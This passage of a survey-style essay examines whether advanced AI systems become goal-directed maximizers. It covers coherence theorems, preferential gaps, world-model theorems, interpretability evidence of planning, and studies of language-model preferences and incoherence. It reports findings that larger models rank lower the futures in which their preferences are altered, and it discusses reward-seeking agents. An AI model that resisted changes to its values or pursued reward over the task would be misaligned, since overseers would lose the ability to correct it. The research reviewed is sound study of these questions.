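The agent scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximizes this function. Another version gives 1 to every complete history in which the agent does what its policy says, and 0 to all others. With either version, any behavior maximizes some utility function, so "utility maximizer" is an even broader term than "plan", which Agre had complained could be stretched to cover any orderly behavior.

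The looping robot also passes this test. Its policy is to switch whenever a preferred behavior becomes available, so a full round earns 3, while refusing the last switch would earn only 2. The contradiction disappears because the function assigns values to histories, so "collecting" can have a different value from "collecting after a trip through exploring and recharging".

Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximizes a utility function of this kind, and nobody can exploit it, but it does not seem to be pursuing a goal. It might even contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements. Intelligence alone therefore does not imply that an agent is goal-directed. Shah also points out that Omohundro assumes goal-directedness, without establishing it, to reach his conclusions about self-protection and resources.

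Shah does not conclude that advanced AI will lack goals. He agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but considers this an empirical fact about people. He also expects an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

Coherence rules out more behavior if the utility function can depend on only part of a history. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (John Wentworth, 2024) assumes that each action has one certain result and that the agent's values concern only the state of the world at a final time. Two histories that end in the same state must then have the same value, which rules out Shah's construction. If more energy at the end is better, the robot's loop is wasteful. But the assumption that the agent values final states already includes much of what "goal-directed"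 was supposed to mean.

Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but asks when it is useful to describe a system as a maximizer. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior treats it as a maximizer. A program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict the twitching robot. A program that modeled the whole world and looked for the action with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. Most people, though, predict a chess program's moves better by asking what they would do to win than by working through its code by hand.

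By this standard the looping robot is not a maximizer, because its three override rules are a shorter description than any utility function that produces the loop. Shah replied that many of his relatives understand their laptops best as pursuing goals, yet they need not worry about the laptops taking over the world. This is a good objection to the version of the test that depends on what a particular observer finds convenient, but a weaker one to the version that depends on the shortest program. A commenter made the more practical objection that someone would have to work out how a proposed AI behaves to find out whether it is best described as a maximizer, and could then check directly whether it would deceive people.

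### Grace's pressure toward coherence

Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts page, accepts that any behavior could be coherent. For example, a customer who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back ends up where she started with less money, as in a money pump, but her choices are coherent if she wanted a few days in Paris. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), however, Grace argues that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent inside.

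She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Only the second couple has a conflict, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it.

In another of her examples, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves a dollar by agreeing to evenings only. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes the program upgraded to get. An observer could say that the program wanted this sequence. But if it was trying to get good memberships and save money, and weighed the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

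Grace identifies three sources of pressure: the agent may correct itself, its makers or a selection process may correct it, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She expects the corrected agent to resemble the original. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything between 10 and 15 blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as 12, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. She also expects the corrected agent to waste less and so push harder in one direction. A company that rotates among three chief executives with different priorities gets less done than it would under any one of them.

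She does not claim that this pressure is strong. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still make inconsistent choices between gambles.

Shah answered that Grace had assumed an agent that cares about something. In the discussion below the post, Grace distinguished "weakly" having goals, or being driven toward something at least sometimes, from "strongly" having them, or pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Her argument concerns the move from weak to strong goals, and Shah agreed that it made sense there, though neither knew how great the pressure was. He still saw no proof that an intelligent system must have weak goals to begin with, and gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as an example of one that might not.

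Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought the problem began earlier, with the idea of an agent's internal preferences. He compared expected utility to the health points of characters in a game. One might prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but nobody knows what a person's health points are. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such a number would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would be a poor guide for designing an artificial liver.

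Ngo's objection matters more for a trained network than for the looping robot. An engineer can identify the robot's three preferences from its wiring, but researchers usually have to infer a network's preferences from its behavior, as Mazeika and colleagues (2025) do with language models in *Utility Engineering*.

### Thornley on options that an agent cannot compare

Grace and Shah both assumed that incoherent agents are open to sure losses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley questioned this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), finding that none of the theorems cited by writers on AI risk proves that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do show that an agent can be led into losing bets, but they restrict only its beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class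 theorem also concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks an advanced agent could do without the completeness condition. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If she still has no preference once the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

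An agent with a gap between the egg and the album could fall for a money pump, but she doesn't have to. Suppose someone offers her the album for her egg, then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. She has no preference against either trade, so she might accept both and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option she ranks strictly below one she has already turned down. She turned down keeping the egg when she made the first trade, so she refuses to buy it back for the album and a dollar. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades, she can follow this rule to avoid every money pump of this kind without acting against a preference.

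Thornley's title overstates the argument. The theorems exist and describe agents that avoid certain losses, but they don't show that these agents must maximize unless we assume their preferences are complete. The argument also doesn't justify the looping robot's behavior, because the robot has a rule for every pair of behaviors, which leaves no gaps in its preferences, and its strict preferences form a cycle.

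*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth, gives a different reason to expect gaps in an agent's preferences to close. An agent with incomplete preferences can be modeled as a committee in which any member may veto a trade. Suppose two people share a mushroom pizza. Both would rather have pepperoni, but they disagree about anchovy. One vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, so they miss a later chance to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. They could have done better by agreeing in advance to accept certain trades. Wentworth argues that such agreements tend to complete the committee's preferences.

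Thornley replied in the comments that a committee that foresees the pepperoni can make the first swap without completing its preferences. If it cannot foresee the pepperoni, it does not know what it missed and has no reason to change. Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades will come, even if they think ahead. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future trade as a gamble and apply the same rule.

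Thornley conceded more about outside influences. A designer who can foresee the trades might complete the preferences of an agent that can't, and training might do so too. Even then the benefit depends on which trades are likely. Suppose that half the time choosing mushroom means missing something better than mushroom, and half the time choosing anchovy means missing something better than anchovy. If the agent chooses mushroom with probability *p*, its chance of a dominated outcome is

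0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5,

whatever *p* is, so fixing its choice in advance achieves nothing. If the chances are 60% and 40%, always choosing anchovy reduces the risk to 40%.

Thornley is interested in gaps because he hopes agents with incomplete preferences would be easier to shut down. He admits one serious limitation. The usual reason for an agent to protect its preferences from change does not apply to a gap, because if somebody replaced the gap with a preference, the agent's later choices would not look bad by its present standards.

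### Who would repair the loop

No part of the looping robot detects that the loop is a loss. Its recharging layer may read the battery, but a falling reading only makes it try to recharge. According to AI Impacts, an agent can correct itself only if it detects the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, treats the loss as a reason for consistency, and can alter its own preferences. A robot with fixed wiring meets none of these conditions. The AI Impacts example also assumes that the person wants to keep her money. Similarly, an empty battery would be a loss to the robot only if it had a preference about energy.

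The designer would notice the flat battery. She wants cans collected, so she has a reason to fix the wiring even if the robot has no reason to want it fixed. Her repair might take any of these forms:

| Repair | Effect on the loop | Does the robot get a single objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Recharging becomes available only when the battery is low, and then overrides everything | The loop disappears | No, only a fixed ranking for each battery condition |
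| The robot stays in each behavior for at least ten minutes | The loop remains, but the robot does some work at every stage | No, the circular rules remain |
| The robot remembers what it gave up and follows Thornley's rule | It stops after one switch | No, but it now needs a memory |
| The robot predicts how many cans each choice will yield and takes the highest | A switch happens only if it is expected to bring in more cans | Yes |

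Thornley's rule causes a problem for this robot that it would not cause for an agent with transitive preferences. After the robot leaves collecting for exploring, it must refuse to recharge, because it ranks recharging below collecting, which it gave up. This violates its own rule that recharging overrides exploring, and the robot will never recharge unless somebody clears its memory of that choice.

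Only the last repair makes the robot maximize an objective, and it is the most demanding because the robot must be able to predict the results of its actions. An engineer trying to fix a flat battery would probably choose the first repair. An observer could then assign numbers to the robot's ranking and call it a utility function, but the robot would have no more reason than before to stop somebody from unplugging its dock.

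A training process could also repair the loop. If it tested many versions of the controller and kept those that brought back the most cans, it would tend to discard versions that wasted energy in circles, without any version having to detect its own mistake. But training can penalize only loops that occur during training, so the circular rules may survive if nobody covers the dock in the simulation. Training also rewards results without specifying how the controller produces them, so it could arrive at any of the four repairs, including the one with an explicit goal if the controller can make the necessary predictions.

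Training data can add to the pressure toward maximizing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of collecting human judgments to align AI systems, in which people must always pick one of two answers and cannot call them incomparable. Such forced choices can make a fully rational person look less than rational. The criticism is fair, since a record of forced choices contains no judgments of incomparability for a system to learn. It does not settle whether a system trained on such data ends up with complete preferences of its own.

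Even complete and consistent preferences need not be about the state of the world as a whole. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a trading program that makes the same trade a profit-maximizing program would make if that trade is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. This program maximizes a utility function over actions. It can be as good at legal trading as the program it copies, but its utility function doesn't reward breaking the law for extra profit.

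The post replaces the coherence argument with practical questions about which agents are easier to train, which ones companies will want to deploy, and which ones win in competition. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, a philosophical study of the same argument, similarly suggests that clarifying what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop sometimes matters more than formally modeling its decision procedure.

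The LessWrong post estimates very roughly that training a constrained agent might cost twice as much as training an unconstrained one, because developers could first train the unconstrained agent and then train another to imitate it within limits. This would not help if the unconstrained agent could cause a catastrophe before anyone copied it. The post also concedes that outcomes are often easier to judge than actions. A trading firm learns its profit every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

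## What broad competence requires inside an agent (2022–2026)

Coherence arguments concern an agent's preferences and leave open what it has to know to do many different things well. Brooks thought that competent action did not require complete internal models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem as an answer to Brooks. It proves that any agent able to carry out a wide enough range of multi-step tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

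They grant that Brooks's view had held up well until then. Many recent agents that handle a wide range of tasks are "model-free", meaning their designers did not give them a component for predicting the results of actions. The theorem concerns what such agents learn even without being given that component.

### The agent and its goals

The environment has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent can choose from at least two actions. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. It depends only on that state and action, and it never changes. The agent can always see which state it is in. It can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, so no mistake is permanent, unlike the wrongly set switches in Jonsson and Bäckström's proof. A world model here is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with a limit on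 their error.

The agent receives its goals as input. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Goals can also form a sequence that the agent has to complete in order. The number of goals in the sequence is its depth, *n*. Two sequences can be joined by "or". In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to choose the option more likely to work.

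The failure rate δ sets how far the agent may fall short of the best possible one. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.5 and the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. The definition does not require the agent's preferences to be complete or consistent, so the dispute over coherence does not affect the theorem.

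### Reading the odds from an agent's choices

The proof uses either-or goals that amount to bets. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. Its goal is either to press a red button and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than *k* times. The robot cannot change the door's chance of opening, so its only important decision is which button to press.

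| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect agent changes from blue to red when *k* reaches 7. An observer who has never seen the door can divide 7 by 10 and estimate that it opens 70% of the time. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse button as long as its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could therefore change buttons at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 60% and 80%. It can't change at 5, because red's chance of success there is 15%, less than half of blue's 85%.

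More pushes make the estimate more precise. Each push adds two goals to the sequence, and the button adds one, so ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21. For an estimate P̂ of the true probability P, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P and δ are both 0.5, the largest possible error is 0.1 at a depth of 101 and 0.01 at a depth of 10,001. So even an agent that fails fairly often must have an accurate model if it maintains this success rate over very long sequences.

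Rare events are an exception. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the error bound is about 0.0045 even for an agent with no failures at depth 101, more than four times the probability. The agent could meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that the event can happen.

These goals are rather odd, since nobody would ask a robot to have a door open at most seven times in ten. An agent could be good at useful jobs but poor at these goals, and then the theorem would not apply to it. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of such goals, and they expect other sets of simple tasks would also be enough.

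### Recovering a model from trained agents

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from a record of random actions, and the procedure then estimated the world's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The table shows the average error for groups of ten agents:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
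|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much less when the agents had little experience, presumably because the procedure cannot recover knowledge that an agent lacks. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The errors were still low on average, which suggests that the procedure works more widely than the proof guarantees.

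But the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment is a fair test of the procedure, which had no access to that model. It doesn't test whether agents not built to learn a model acquire one anyway, and the paper relies on the proof for that claim.

### Agents that only need the next step

A second theorem covers agents whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect, no procedure can use its choices to bound any of the world's probabilities.

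This is because the agent needs to know only which action is best for each outcome it might want. In a world where all actions have the same effects, every action is equally good, so any set of choices is perfect, whether the outcome is certain or impossible. The agent's choices may show that pushing a door is at least as likely to open it as knocking, but they don't show whether pushing works 90% of the time or 1%.

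The lowest layer of Brooks's robot Allen worked in a similar way, reacting to the latest sonar readings without estimating where the robot would be ten steps later. The second theorem gives some formal support to the claim that a machine can respond well from moment to moment without a model. The match is inexact because the theorem is about agents that accept any immediate goal, while this layer could only keep the robot away from objects.

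The two theorems also help show where Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model is right and where it is wrong. A robot can use sensors instead of a stored record of where things are, but sensors can't detect what would follow from an action it hasn't taken. The agent in the first theorem sees the complete state of its world at every moment, and it still has to have learned the probabilities of its actions' outcomes.

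### Agents that act at random or cannot see

The original proof assumes an agent that sees everything and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that choose partly at random, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would pick the better button half the time, which is enough to meet a failure rate of 0.5, but we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker for agents that choose partly at random. With P at 0.5, δ at 0.25 and 50 pushes, the largest possible error is about 0.14, compared with 0.08 for an agent that never chooses at random.

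The result for partial observation is stranger because it applies even to an agent that cannot tell any states apart. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so a blind robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as necessary. The robot needs knowledge only to make its first choice, which is between the buttons. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the robot can achieve one without detecting it.

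If the goals referred instead to what the agent observes, a completely blind agent could be perfect while knowing nothing about its world. Cifuentes leaves open how much of a model could then be recovered and adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. These limits are important for real robots, because engineers often have to judge success from sensor readings and time is rarely unlimited.

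Cifuentes also answers part of the complaint about odd goals. For agents that do not choose at random, simpler bets are enough, such as whether the door will open three times in a row or stay shut five times in a row.

### A model that the agent may never use

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can work out the probabilities from the agent's choices, but they state that this does not show whether the agent uses a model to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would also "contain" a world model in their sense, although Ginsberg's count of universal plans suggests how large such a table could become. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

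A defender of Brooks could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that a robot needs anything like a map. This defense is reasonable for a short list of tasks but less so as the list grows, because stored answers take up more memory, which the theorem does not take into account.

The theorem matters to the argument about AI risk mainly because an agent that meets its conditions, unlike Pengi, has information it could in principle use to pursue any goal in its environment, including goals nobody has given it. If advanced AI systems are like this, their goals may be easier to separate from their skills than Pengi's were.

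The theorem does not imply that the agent has any lasting goal of its own. Somebody else supplies each goal, and an agent that did nothing between requests could satisfy the definition. The theorem does not apply to Genghis, because its behaviors were fixed and nobody could give it a new goal.

### A network that plans its moves in Sokoban

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses predictions to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban therefore lies outside Richens and colleagues' theorem, which applies only where the agent can always return to earlier states.

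The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves and has no built-in planner. It has three layers, keeps some memory from one move to the next, and runs three rounds of computation before each move. Networks of this type had already outperformed MuZero, a system with an explicit planner, at Sokoban. Either planning or a large collection of good habits could have explained that result.

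Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They thought the network might store a plan square by square, so they looked for two kinds of information about each square: the direction, if any, from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off it.

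They looked for this information with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict it from the network's internal activity. A probe given only the 32 numbers the network held for a square did far better than one given the contents of that square on the board. The network had evidently computed a good deal about its future moves.

When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the player had to stand still for the first five moves, the predictions became more accurate during the wait. The network began to solve more puzzles with this extra time at about the point in training when the probes could first decode its plans reliably. It could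 therefore make use of time to think, which Ginsberg had complained that a controller like Pengi could not do.

Probes can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short route. They then altered its internal activity so that the squares on the short route read "never" and an arrow pointed along the long one. They counted a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route:

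| What had to take the long route | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The player | 90–99%, depending on the layer | 28–34% |
| A box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The results for random directions varied widely from one set to another, so the comparison for the player's route is noisier than it looks from the averages. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, at 81% against 4%. This result and the growing routes are together strong evidence that the network makes plans and acts on them.

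The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests mostly on selected examples. Sokoban also suited the method unusually well. The network's internal grid matched the board, so the researchers knew where to look. They report signs of planning in one other kind of network and one other game, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), examines a Sokoban network of the same design and traces its planning to the parts that represent routes and the parts that extend them.

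These experiments changed the player's route but not the goal, and the boxes still ended up on the targets. The network clearly stores plans, but the experiments do not show whether it also stores a description of the solved puzzle that someone could replace.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, nonetheless plans ahead when writing verse. Anthropic reports that its researchers had first guessed that Claude wrote verse word by word, without much forethought.

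The researchers built a more readable approximation of the network out of "features", each of which tends to respond to something recognizable, such as a particular word. They traced which features influenced which, then tested their explanations on the original network. Given a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

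Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to prepare for "habit" instead and change the middle of the line to fit. The researchers also took a feature for "green" from another poem and activated it at the line break. When they activated either "rabbit" or "green" this way in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. After a first line about clouds and rain, for example, it wrote, "And all the world is wet and green." In the "grab it" poem, the same change had an effect only at the line break.

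Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the model does not always plan, or their approximation missed some of the features. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. So the study shows that this model sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often.

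Studies of other models have had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of rhyme planning in 23 openly available models, some quite small. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that changing the features for a rhyme also changes the words leading up to it, but the effect exceeds the ordinary variation between attempts only in the larger models. According to *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the internal activity of three families of models, but found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on this information.

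Some of the disagreement may come from the tests. Adding a strong signal for "green" shows whether a model can respond to such a signal, but researchers have to remove or replace the existing signal to learn whether the model normally relies on one. A model could respond to an added signal without normally relying on one. The broad claim about 23 models depends on adding signals, so it is less secure than the result for "rabbit" in Claude, where Lindsey and colleagues used both methods.

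The planned word in Claude is an explicit goal by the test used for STRIPS. The network stores a representation of how the line should end and uses it to choose earlier words, and if somebody replaces that representation, the network writes a different line. No programmer wrote this goal into the network, which distinguishes it from the goals in STRIPS, Allen and Toto. The goal is also very small, since it determines only how one line of verse ends.

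## Whether trained systems pursue one stable objective (2022–2026)

An objective-maximizer's goal, unlike a planned rhyme, has to govern all of the system's actions across tasks. If a language model has such a goal, training must have produced it.

### What the reward does

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. The network acts, a program scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest of these algorithms, the adjustment after action *a* in situation *s* is

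Δθ = α × *R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where θ stands for the parameters, α sets the size of the step, *R* is the reward that followed, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gave to the action. The last term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. A high reward therefore makes the network more likely to act the same way in similar situations.

The reward appears only in this formula. The network receives a description of the situation, and it keeps working after training, when nobody computes a reward. STRIPS, in contrast, used its goal formula every time it made a plan.

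Many people nevertheless expected very capable trained systems to seek reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. For example, an agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would have to choose the reward over the pizza. An agent could meet this definition without representing reward internally, so Turner is describing an as-if goal. He limits his claim to algorithms like REINFORCE, which do not give the network a model of its environment.

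The argument shows that reward need not become the system's goal, but doesn't rule out that it will. A network that has learned to predict what its trainers reward might use that prediction to choose actions, since this would also earn high scores. A network can learn something complicated from a simple training algorithm, as the Sokoban network did when it learned to plan.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Turner and colleagues, 2023) examined a small case, a network rewarded for steering a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, so heading for the corner worked as well as heading for the cheese. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels of internal activity that tracked the cheese and could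 partly redirect the mouse by changing them. By the test used for STRIPS, the cheese was an explicit goal, but it was one of several, and the layout of the maze affected which one guided the mouse.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

A language model's aims are harder to guess from its training, because developers first train it to predict an enormous variety of text and only then adjust it with examples and rewards. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues looked for aims in models' choices. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, "A" or "B". They asked repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a utility function to the answers.

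Their method gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted chance that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal curve. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

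The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the looping robot's, whereas random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Larger models' valuations of gambles also came closer to what expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

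These results are good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently when asked. They are weaker evidence that the preferences are complete, because a model that could only answer "A" or "B" could not report one of Thornley's preferential gaps. The averaging also hides some inconsistency. A model that always answered "A" would give contradictory answers whenever the researchers swapped the options, but the procedure would record it as indifferent.

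GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a value its developers presumably did not intend. Larger models also tended to give lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show that present models actively resist change. Different large models produced similar rankings, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training text. The models may have learned similar values from that text, or only similar ways of answering such questions.

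### Whether the ranking affects the work

A ranking matters more to the risk argument if it influences what a model does when nobody is asking about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated the pairwise questions and obtained utility functions that predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. They then gave each model writing tasks framed as a competition in which, if its essay won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three language models judged each pair of essays without knowing which outcome went with which essay.

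Across essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, the text written for the preferred outcome won an average of 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Results were similar across the four tasks, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

The models could have done better work, because telling them how important it was to do well produced the better text in 77% of comparisons. The consequences of success also affected quality, which fell when success would fund something plainly harmful. Text written under that condition won only 40.5% of comparisons against text with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this response may come from that training rather than from the ranking.

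The study gives a strong reason not to treat a fitted utility function as a motive, at least for effort in writing. The rankings may still affect other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An imaginary sponsor may also be too weak an incentive, though the original questions were just as hypothetical.

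Other work questions how far the consistency extends. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes the stated preferences in Mazeika and colleagues' study from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices among actual tasks. It reports that another study of revealed preferences found only moderate coherence. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for amounts of money rather than rankings. If a person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a mug, then $10 should make up for receiving the mug instead of the lamp. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the result doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But amounts matter to an agent that maximizes expected utility, because it cannot work out from a ranking alone how much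 risk an outcome is worth.

### Systematic and random errors

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, argued in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) that fears about AI are based on the assumption that a superintelligent system would also be "supercoherent", consistently pursuing one goal. He noted that people are the cleverest animals but often work against themselves. He asked one group to rank animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another to rank them by coherence, and those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

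Opinions about coherence are weak evidence, so he and others looked for a measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. With suitable definitions,

error = bias² + variance,

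and the researchers call variance divided by error the *error-incoherence*. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests a model's code passed on each attempt. With three invented models and two tests, the calculation goes as follows:

| Chance of passing test 1 | Chance of passing test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
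|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The first two models fail equally often, but only the first fails predictably. The third is the best at programming but has the highest error-incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming, and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was much less consistent but had almost the same accuracy.

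The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, and their errors on easy questions were more systematic. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

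These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model may rank 500 outcomes in a stable order and still introduce a different bug each time it writes a long program. The two studies also use "consistent" differently. The utility function summarizes many answers to each pair of outcomes, while error-incoherence reflects how much individual answers differ. Because error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, it can rise even as answers become less random. If a larger model cut its bias² from 30 to 4 and its variance from 10 to 6, its error-incoherence would rise from 25% to 60%.

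### Objections to the measurement

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a LessWrong post, RobertM argues that this definition has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. By that definition, a broken model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly coherent. He also argues that the paper's abstract emphasizes the exceptions, since larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments. Errors caused by lack of ability, like those of the small networks in the imitation experiment, can be systematic without showing that a model has the wrong goal.

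These are fair complaints. In a reply, the researchers' side agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

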